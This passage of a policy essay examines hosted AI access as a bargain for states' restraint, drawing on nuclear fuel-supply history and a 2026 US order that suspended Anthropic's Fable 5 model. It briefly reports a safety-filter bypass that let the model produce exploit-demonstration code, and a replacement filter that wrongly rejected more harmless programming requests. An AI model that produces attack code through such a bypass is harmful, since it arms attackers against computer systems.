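The recipient must also have a reason to keep its promise. Suppose cheating, for example by secretly distilling the hosted model, would gain it G = 100. Cheating can gain it more than staying outside the deal because a cheater can copy the supplier's model. The supplier detects cheating with probability d and then cuts off access, in which case the recipient loses B + L = 250. The recipient complies when its expected loss from cheating, d × 250, is at least 100, so d must be at least 0.4.

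| Invented case | A | L | Highest acceptable yearly risk of an undeserved cut-off | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 150 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Better alternative | 70 | 150 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Less dependence on the service | 40 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Dependence makes the promise easier to enforce but the deal harder to accept. A supplier could make both easier by offering a more valuable service. If B rises to 150 in the starting case, the recipient accepts a cut-off risk of up to 0.37, and a detection rate of 0.33 is enough to deter cheating. But a better model is also more worth copying, so G would probably rise too.

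Undeserved cut-offs also make cheating more tempting. If the supplier cuts off one recipient in five each year whether or not they cheat, recipients have less to lose by cheating. The chance that inspectors detect cheating must then rise from 0.4 to 0.5 to deter it.

The table's calculation covers only one year, so a better alternative does not affect compliance in it. If the supplier shuts out a cheater for five more years, the cheater also loses the difference between B and A in each of those years. Ignoring undeserved cut-offs, the chance of detection needed for compliance is then 0.18 when the alternative is worth 40 and 0.25 when it is worth 70. A better alternative therefore makes a state less willing to sign and, once it has signed, more willing to cheat.

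This arithmetic counts a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as equally bad, but real governments may be more cautious and consider the second worse. A health minister who would have to explain why the hospitals had stopped working might refuse even a small risk.

### What the recipient could use instead

For most countries, A now depends largely on open-weight models, and the strongest of these are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

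The lag seems to be longer in cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October 2026 and ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

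The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be closer to what users experience.

The same lag in months can mean different values of A for different users. A four-month lag would hardly matter to a ministry that mostly translates and drafts documents, but it might matter a good deal to a bank whose attackers have a newer model. The lag comparisons also cover only released models, so a supplier could widen the gap by offering an unreleased one.

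Downloading an open-weight model is free, but running a large one takes AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found only 30 countries host public cloud data centres with such chips. A government elsewhere can run a smaller model on ordinary servers or pay a foreign company to host a larger one. Paying a foreign host may still create some of the dependence the government wanted to avoid, but losing that host is less disruptive because the government can move the same model to any other company with enough chips.

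China also has commercial and political reasons to keep the alternative attractive. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that Chinese developers release weights as part of a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent. It also found that American companies have no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. The committee was making a case for American action, so its account of Chinese motives deserves some caution. Williams (2026) supports the commercial finding, warning in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open rival.

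This alternative may get worse. The same committee believes that China has begun to make money from its open-weight strategy, and a developer that wants revenue might not release the weights of its best new models. The committee also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities distilled from American models. If that is right, American providers that stopped distillation would protect their models and also make their own offer more attractive by comparison.

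Most countries cannot train a frontier model from scratch, but a domestic programme can also mean adapting an open-weight model to local languages and laws, which is much cheaper. A country that does this depends on foreign developers only for the next model to adapt.

A supplier could try to lower A by restricting open weights, but Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that this would backfire unless governments also offered a supervised alternative. Some users would turn to unapproved tools, some would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others would move to providers outside Western rules. Activity would shift to places where nobody can audit it. Gomes compares this to the attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because people could copy the code.

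The evidence for this shift is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people get around controls on chips and office software, but not how many would get around a limit on weights or whether the limit would still reduce the worst misuse. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks in some cases, particularly those involving extreme capabilities.

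Gomes prefers to leave weights open and build checks into the chips that run them. But Gomes also considers something close to a hosted bargain, restriction combined with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and expects this to keep more activity where auditors can see it than restriction alone would. Gomes objects that access through an API would still leave countries dependent on a foreign platform, however low the price.

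American policy also faces a practical obstacle because the US government can restrict only American weights. A would therefore fall very little, and more of it would come from China.

### Which states have restraint to offer

Few states could break a promise not to train frontier models. According to Epoch AI estimates that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China has about 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

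China's restraint would therefore be worth the most to the United States, but judging by the invented numbers, hosted access is unlikely to secure it. Suppose a state that can train frontier models values its own programme at 90 and would gain 300 by cheating. It would accept hosted access only if the yearly risk of an undeserved cut-off was below 0.04. Even certain detection would not deter it, because the 250 it would lose is less than the 300 it would gain. The supplier would also have to offer something like a share in decisions or a matching limit on its own development.

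A state with few chips and no frontier developers might have an alternative worth only 10, so it would accept a cut-off risk of up to 0.36. The supplier would not need to monitor it, because it would have no means to break its promise and so nothing to gain from trying. But the supplier would get no additional restraint in return, so the access would amount to aid.

Such a promise might still become valuable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run would need about one-eightieth as much computing after four years, and many more countries could afford it. States will accept the least in return for a promise when they do not yet expect to need the freedom they are giving up. But a later government might want that freedom back, and by then it would also have better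 alternatives to the exchange.

Some states without frontier developers can already offer other kinds of restraint. Malaysia and Singapore can control who rents chips in their data centres. The Netherlands can refuse to export the machines that print advanced chips. A state with a large market can decide which foreign models to admit. These states would lose real business by promising not to pass on chips or host another country's training runs, and a supplier would have reason to offer access in return.

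Stanford FSI, an institute for international studies, lists market power and valuable local data among the things such middle powers can bargain with. It warns that a state may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers will then find ways around it. It also finds that AI debates in many of these countries are mainly about dependence and assured access, and that large-scale dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks seem remote to them. A supplier therefore could not count on these governments to value restraint for its own sake and would have to compensate them fully for it.

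### States that stay outside

A supplier can also make a bargain more attractive by penalizing refusal. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose this in their draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. Normally, members could buy AI chips from one another but would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders.

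In this design, membership mainly gives a state the right to own chips, under inspection. Outsiders could still rent computing time in member countries, subject to the same checks on its use, and the basic rules would not stop them from using hosted models. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban outsiders from both if it needed to put more pressure on them. So a state would have hosted access without promising anything, but might lose it later for refusing to join.

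In a separate post on states that stay out, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work, and poorer members would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the monitoring costs. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services, limits on raw materials and other supplies, and sabotage of prohibited research. If a project seemed to be heading towards superintelligence, the draft agreement would allow military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

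Leaving would be harder than under the NPT. A member would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three, and hand over its large chip clusters or make them unusable before it left. It would remain open to attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

In the worked example, these penalties lower A, the yearly value of staying outside. If A fell to −50, the recipient would accept hosted access with a yearly cut-off risk of up to 0.60, even though the service would be no better. The recipient's signature would then be little evidence that the benefits were worth having, and it might leave as soon as the penalties eased.

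The pressure also depends on China taking part, because states could otherwise buy chips from Chinese suppliers. The MIRI team expects that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could keep advanced chips from almost anyone else.

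## The power to cut off supply

Revocability is a supplier's ability to end the use of a benefit after the recipient has begun to receive it. Hosted access is more revocable than reactor fuel or chips, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* presented this as the main attraction of hosted access.

The threat of a cut-off gives a recipient a reason to keep its promise, but suppliers also cut off supply for reasons unrelated to the promise. A supplier may learn something that makes the sale look dangerous, or it may use the service as pressure in another quarrel, such as one over trade or a war. Keeping the promise protects a recipient only against a cut-off for breach. In the worked example, undeserved cut-offs over security worries and politics made the deal less attractive and cheating more attractive.

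Suppliers and recipients often disagree about which kind of cut-off has taken place. The United States and India disagreed for years about the fuel for two reactors north of Mumbai.

### Tarapur

When India chose its first power reactors in the early 1960s, France had offered to sell it reactors without safeguards. India instead took American reactors under partial safeguards because the US Export-Import Bank offered a favourable loan, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. It accepted inspections at one site in return for a cheap loan, about five years before the NPT made such trades a general rule.

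India and the United States signed their agreement on 8 August 1963, according to the IAEA's *INFCIRC/154*, a later agreement on safeguards at the Tarapur power station. Singh writes in an opinion column, *Fact file of US nuclear policy in South Asia*, that the United States undertook to supply enriched uranium until 1993, and that a contract of May 1966 barred India from buying fuel elsewhere. India gave up the protection of a second supplier in exchange for a thirty-year American promise of fuel. General Electric built two 210-megawatt reactors at Tarapur, which began commercial operation in October 1969.

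In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. None of it came from Tarapur. India had not joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid the test. The heavy-water contract allowed only peaceful uses, and India maintained that a peaceful explosion was one of them.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011), the United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, and a few years later halted its own nuclear exports to India. It did so under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978. After a grace period of about two years, the act allowed American fuel exports only to countries with safeguards on all their peaceful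 nuclear activities, even under agreements already in force. India accepted safeguards at Tarapur but refused to extend them to its whole programme.

Deliveries became unreliable before the act passed. In March 1978 a government statement to the Parliament of India (1978) reported that 7.6 tonnes of fuel due in September 1977 had been late because Congress was still considering the bill. Carter had told the same parliament in January that the fuel would come, and his administration had recommended a licence, but licensing was up to an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1980 its members voted unanimously against two further shipments, and Carter overruled them. Despite India's signed agreement and Carter's public promise, the shipments then depended on the Senate, which let his decision stand by two votes.

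In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply, and French fuel arrived in May 1983. Business India (1993) complained that the United States had applied the 1978 act retroactively and stopped supplying fuel ten years before its obligations ended. It also blamed an American embargo on spare parts for cutting each reactor's rated output from 210 to 160 megawatts. The plant also had trouble with its steam generators, so the embargo may not explain the whole loss. But it shows that a supplier can reduce a plant's output without stopping its fuel. In 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz assured India that the parts would come. Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies' *Who's a Nuclear Threat* (1983) defended Shultz against American critics on the grounds that the United States was contractually obliged to supply the station for thirty years.

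China supplied fuel for the Indian reactors from 1995, after the French contract ended, and Russia did from 2001. The reactors kept running, India never accepted safeguards on its whole programme, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons. So the cut-off doesn't seem to have restrained India.

In the mid-1980s the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argued that Washington had applied too little pressure. It said that controls attached to American exports were "hardly used at all", and that using them vigorously could still have kept India's programme peaceful. This assumed India's other suppliers would join in, but France had gone only as far as keeping Tarapur under safeguards, with American approval.

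The United States had a reason to approve of France replacing it as the fuel supplier for India's Tarapur reactors. Indian officials argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer need American consent to extract plutonium from Tarapur's spent fuel, and French supply avoided testing that claim. A state that lost hosted access without breaking its promise would presumably make a similar argument and consider itself free to train whatever models it liked.

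### The contracts of 1974

India's nuclear test had given its suppliers cause for alarm. Three weeks later, on 9 June 1974, the United States suspended the signing of long-term enrichment contracts with nearly all customers because it was running out of capacity to sell, a reason unrelated to the test.

The US Atomic Energy Commission ran the country's three enrichment plants and was then the only large-scale exporter. Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the episode in a report the following year. The plants could fuel about 290,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, or 320,000 if the commission changed how it ran them and used more natural uranium. The commission had already signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000.

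The commission had helped cause the rush. In 1973 it began requiring customers to sign eight years before their first delivery and to commit to at least ten years of supply. For the transition, it set a deadline of 30 June 1974 for customers who needed first deliveries between mid-1978 and mid-1982. At the end of May its Brussels office expected Western European requests for only seven reactors, but by the deadline it had requests for 33.

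In August the commission announced ordinary contracts for all 15 American requests and for 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 received conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved the recycling of plutonium as reactor fuel. Recycling would have reduced the need for enriched uranium. Three days before leaving office, President Richard Nixon promised that the United States would deliver the fuel in any case.

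Until then, American policy had been first come, first served. One reason, according to the GAO, was that preferential treatment would weaken American assurances of dependability. Under that policy, however, Japan would have received 25 ordinary contracts and Western Europe only one. The commission moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico. During the suspension it had also signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran, because Nixon had made commitments to them. When supply ran short, a customer's place in the queue depended partly on its importance to American diplomacy.

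Existing customers kept their contracts, so this was not a full cut-off. But it damaged confidence among states that had broken no promise. A supplier that hosts AI models could do the same, because every answer takes up time on its chips. If it promised access to fifty countries, its own companies might want the same computers in a busy year.

The GAO warned that doubt about American supply might encourage foreign producers, and that the United States could then lose a dominant supplier's leverage over non-proliferation. Brazil is a common example. The Atomic Energy Commission had put fuel for Brazil's next reactors on conditional contracts less than a year before Brazil made its fuel-cycle deal with West Germany. In 1979 staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that Europeans saw American policies as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might turn elsewhere for material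 and equipment.

The suspension was only one cause of this shift. Two European groups, Urenco and Eurodif, were planning enrichment plants before June 1974, and the 1973 oil embargo had made governments nervous about all imported energy. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), an American law article, concluded that the loss of the US monopoly was perhaps inevitable but that American policies had hastened it.

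### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of partners for defensive computer security work.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a software company in a suit against the order, put the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. By contrast, India had years of warning before American fuel stopped arriving at Tarapur.

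The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, but not to US permanent residents. A hospital in Toronto and a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco therefore needed a licence, while an American living in Toronto did not. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

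Because Anthropic could not tell in real time which of its users were foreign, it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Many of them might have kept access if the order had been more selective or if the company had recorded its customers' nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed online, so most customers could keep working with a somewhat weaker model. The outage is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a country lost every hosted model at once.

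The shutdown still hurt some users who had given no cause for concern. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access in the middle of its evaluation. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that some allies had become less able to defend their computer systems, and several foreign leaders took the shutdown as a warning about relying on American AI.

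On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He cited "significant progress" in talks and the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after about 18 days offline.

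The withdrawal did not entirely end the government's influence over foreign access. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic reported that a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 and that the company was still co-ordinating with the government about other partners, some of them abroad. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, rapid reports of misuse and a share of its computing power for testing and research. Foreign customers had no part in the negotiations that decided when and on what terms their service would resume.

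### Two accounts of the danger

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a bypass in Fable 5's filters, and their report led to the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relayed the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, the bypass made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

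Lutnick's letter instead emphasized an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not describe the evidence for this risk, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

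Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But every other model it tested, including some of Anthropic's older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejected a larger number of harmless requests from programmers.

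If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order removed little capability from potential attackers, who could have switched to another model. The government may have been worried about what else a bypass could unlock. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer filters, and Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. But the order was poorly suited to that concern. It singled out foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the same bypass, and it covered Britain as well as China.

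The poor fit led some people to suspect that the order was motivated by unrelated politics. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

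*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that by the end of June the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A quarrel with one company would not explain that request, which suggests the government was nervous about powerful models more broadly. It probably issued the order because of a new security worry, with bad relations making the order harsher or quicker. Recipients lost the models either way, but the motive affects what they should expect. A better filter can settle a worry about a bypass, but a foreign customer can do nothing about a feud between an American company and its government.

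None of the foreign customers had promised restraint, so the order provides little evidence about whether the United States would use a cut-off fairly to enforce a bargain. It does show that the United States will cut off allies at short notice for reasons unrelated to their conduct, and a recipient would have to weigh that risk before signing.

### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. This matters to other countries because the legal basis determines how easily Washington could do the same again. The Export Administration Regulations let the Commerce Department require licences for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The department normally publishes a rule first, but it can use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company privately that a licence requirement applies to it immediately. Commerce had previously used such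 letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the State Department, describes the use of such a letter against Anthropic as unprecedented.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions Lutnick cited. One covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Both apply to exports, so Commerce also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something when a foreigner used its models.

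In the ordinary sense, an export happens when someone sends or takes an item out of the country. A user in Paris who queries a hosted model receives an answer but not a copy of the model.

If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the regulations also treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". An Anthropic engineer from India who works directly with the weights might well receive such a release, but an ordinary user probably doesn't. Commerce explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology does not count as one. It had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

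The government could answer that access to a hosted model slowly transfers the technology, because a customer can distil the model. The Harvard Law Review compared this with how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and turn it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release either.

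This comparison is reasonable but perhaps not decisive. A distiller does not reconstruct the weights, which makes distillation look even less like a release of the original technology. But distillation can transfer much of the ability that the controls are meant to protect, and a court inclined to defer to the government on national security might care more about that ability than about the form it takes.

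Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that a model's answer might itself be a controlled export. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, and the control list includes some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore qualify. This theory fits the wording of the regulations better, because the user does receive the answer. But it would support controls only on particular answers. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

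The House of Representatives strengthened the doubt in January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove uncertainty.

Rozenshtein nevertheless found the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". They may differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, including the legal provisions it relied on.

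Sanctions law might give the government a stronger legal basis in some cases. American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, so the government wouldn't have to show that a hosted model's answer is an export. But the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Governments also generally aim sanctions at particular adversaries, so it would be awkward to use them against the whole world because of a flaw in a filter.

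### The lawsuit and Congress

The courts had a chance to settle the question when Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada, who could no longer do their jobs. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. It argued, among other things, that using a hosted model is not a release of technology and that the models and their answers are protected informational materials.

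Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported at the end of July. No judge had ruled on the order. One of Legion's lawyers warned that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for a client, but the suit had left the legal position unchanged.

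Members of Congress had meanwhile written to Commerce on 18 June to ask for the facts behind the claimed military-intelligence risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

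This leaves a recipient with little protection even if the order was unlawful. Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning but complied the same evening because it faced criminal penalties for refusing. A lawsuit takes months, and the government can make it pointless by restoring access before a judgment. The November 2026 rule on rented compute also leaves open whether a model's answer is an export, since its licence requirements apply to the chips in data centres.

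### Cut-offs by companies

Companies have also withdrawn hosted services without an order from their own government. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would begin blocking their use of its API on 9 July. OpenAI had never officially offered the API in China, so it was enforcing existing terms that many customers had evaded. Chinese AI companies immediately offered those customers free usage and help with switching, and gained business as a result. The cut-off was also incomplete, because Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, continued to serve eligible business customers in China.

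In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions to companies anywhere in the world that were more than half owned by firms from China or another country it did not serve. Its main reasons were that such companies might have to share data or co-operate with Chinese intelligence services, and that they might distil its models. A Chinese-owned business in Singapore could lose access without having moved or misused the service. Anthropic cut off a whole class of customers over a security worry, though some of them had presumably done nothing wrong. It may have had little choice if it wanted to stop distillation, because a provider cannot easily tell an honest subsidiary from one that passes the model's answers to its parent company.

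The case of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, comes closest to a cutoff over unrelated politics. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of Nayara. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara over Russia's war in Ukraine, and within days Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams messaging. Neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had imposed those sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data under licences it had paid for. Microsoft restored the service a few days later, before the court had decided the case.

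Email is easier to replace than an advanced AI model, and Nayara had moved to an Indian provider while it waited. But the case shows another risk that a bargain between two governments would not remove by itself. A written promise of hosted access from the United States to India would have bound the American government, but it would not have stopped Microsoft from obeying European sanctions to protect its business in Europe.

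## Guarantees of supply

Nuclear suppliers have offered recipients fuel-supply assurances, which are promises or reserves meant to keep reactor fuel available if a supplier stops deliveries for political reasons. They hope that a state that can count on fuel will see less need for its own enrichment plant.

Most of the schemes now in force grew out of a 2003 call by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, for a new approach to enrichment and reprocessing. Rauf (2015) counted about twelve proposals over the next four years. According to *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study for the US Congress (Nikitin, Andrews and Holt, 2011), an IAEA report of June 2007 arranged the options in three layers: first the ordinary market, then backup promises by suppliers, and finally a physical reserve of low-enriched uranium, the kind that power reactors use.

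### From the market to a reserve

The commercial market is the main assurance of nuclear fuel supply. In 2015 companies in China, France, Russia, the United States and the European group Urenco sold enrichment commercially, and their plants could produce more than the world's reactors needed. A utility that loses one supplier can usually sign with another. It also has time to find one, because a reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings and low-enriched uranium keeps for many years in storage.

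In February 2005, an expert group appointed by ElBaradei suggested three ways to add to this. Suppliers or the IAEA could guarantee deliveries, governments could put existing plants under multinational control, or states could build new plants together. The group concluded that states would join such arrangements only if the incentives suited them, since no law could force them to.

Russia came closest to the joint plant with its International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk in Siberia, which opened in 2007. Companies from Kazakhstan and Ukraine each hold a tenth of the shares. Shareholders get part of the profit and preferential treatment when they buy enrichment, but Russia keeps the technology and always holds a majority. An AI supplier could sell foreign governments a similar minority stake in a data centre that hosts its models. Those governments would get priority when demand is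 high, but no say in whether their access is cut off.

In May 2006, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the six-country concept, a plan to back up nuclear fuel supplies, to the IAEA. If a supplier stopped deliveries for reasons other than non-proliferation, the recipient could ask the IAEA for help. The IAEA would first rule out a commercial or technical cause, to avoid disturbing the market. It would then check that the recipient met safety and security standards and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material and the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The recipient also had to stay out of "sensitive fuel cycle activities", a phrase the six governments did not define. If the recipient met these conditions, the IAEA would help it find another supplier.

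The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, proposed a standard backup clause for enrichment contracts. If one company had to stop supplying for political reasons, the others would deliver the missing enrichment in equal shares.

A company can't keep a promise to supply if its government refuses an export licence. Britain therefore proposed in 2007 that supplier governments promise the licences in advance and that the IAEA decide whether the recipient was in good standing. Harvey points out in *From Theory to Reality* that no court could punish a government that broke this promise. But once the IAEA had certified the recipient, everyone would see that a refusal was political.

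The third layer is enriched uranium held in reserve. Russia owns and pays for a reserve at Angarsk. The American reserve came from 17.4 tonnes of surplus weapons uranium, which contractors diluted to reactor grade. The IAEA has its own bank in Kazakhstan.

| Scheme | Start | What it offers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-country concept | Proposed May 2006 | Help in finding another supplier | IAEA |
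| Russian reserve at Angarsk | December 2010 | 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | IAEA Director General; Russia then hands it over |
| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | March 2011 | Export licences promised in advance | IAEA certifies the recipient; the supplier government issues the licence |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | August 2011 | About 290 tonnes, before sales to cover costs | US government |
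| IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan | October 2019 | 90 tonnes | IAEA Director General |

A reserve protects best against supply cutoffs by governments that do not control it. The American uranium is of little use to a state that has quarrelled with the United States. The Angarsk agreement takes the decision to release the uranium away from Russia, but the uranium is still in Siberia, and a state in a dispute with Russia might wonder whether Russia would let it leave.

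### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's own bank began with a private offer in September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that others gave another $100 million. The United States gave nearly $50 million, the European Union 25 million euros, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The Times of Central Asia put the total at $150 million, enough for an estimated 20 years of operation.

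Turning the money into a working reserve took 13 years. The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010. Negotiations with Kazakhstan took almost three and a half years, which Rauf blames on both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's demands. The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed an agreement in August 2015, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019, according to AKIpress' *IAEA LEU Bank becomes operational with delivery of low enriched uranium* (2019). Kazakhstan leases the building to the IAEA for one euro a year.

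The stock would fill the core of one large reactor, or supply it with three annual reloads. According to the IAEA, the Director General may release uranium to a member state when:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant;
- the state cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in that state;
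- the Board is not considering any safeguards issue concerning the state;
- the state has a safeguards agreement that covers all its peaceful nuclear material.

The state pays the full cost of restocking before the uranium leaves. It may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor, and it needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. Rauf calls these terms stricter than any national export controls, whereas Harvey describes them as basic standards. Rauf and Harvey differ mostly in emphasis. Most states qualify easily, since the NPT already obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept the required safeguards, but they then face tight restrictions on what they can do with the uranium.

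Some supplier states argued that the IAEA should ask for their consent before passing on uranium they had produced, as in an ordinary sale. This would have brought back the political veto that the bank was meant to remove. The IAEA's staff insisted on buying only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose.

Kazakhstan's location was a harder problem to solve by negotiation. The country is landlocked, and its nuclear cargoes travel several thousand kilometres by rail through Russia to St Petersburg. In June 2015 the IAEA signed an agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, that bars Russia from interfering with the shipments. A route through China was apparently also under discussion.

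Before the uranium can be used as fuel, a factory also has to turn it into pellets and load them into assemblies made for one type of reactor. None of the reserves holds finished assemblies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several European utilities worried about their supply of assemblies, because their Soviet-designed reactors ran on ones made in Russia. They solved the problem by signing commercial contracts with other manufacturers, chiefly the American company Westinghouse. The enriched uranium in Kazakhstan would not have helped them.

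### How the IAEA Board received the schemes

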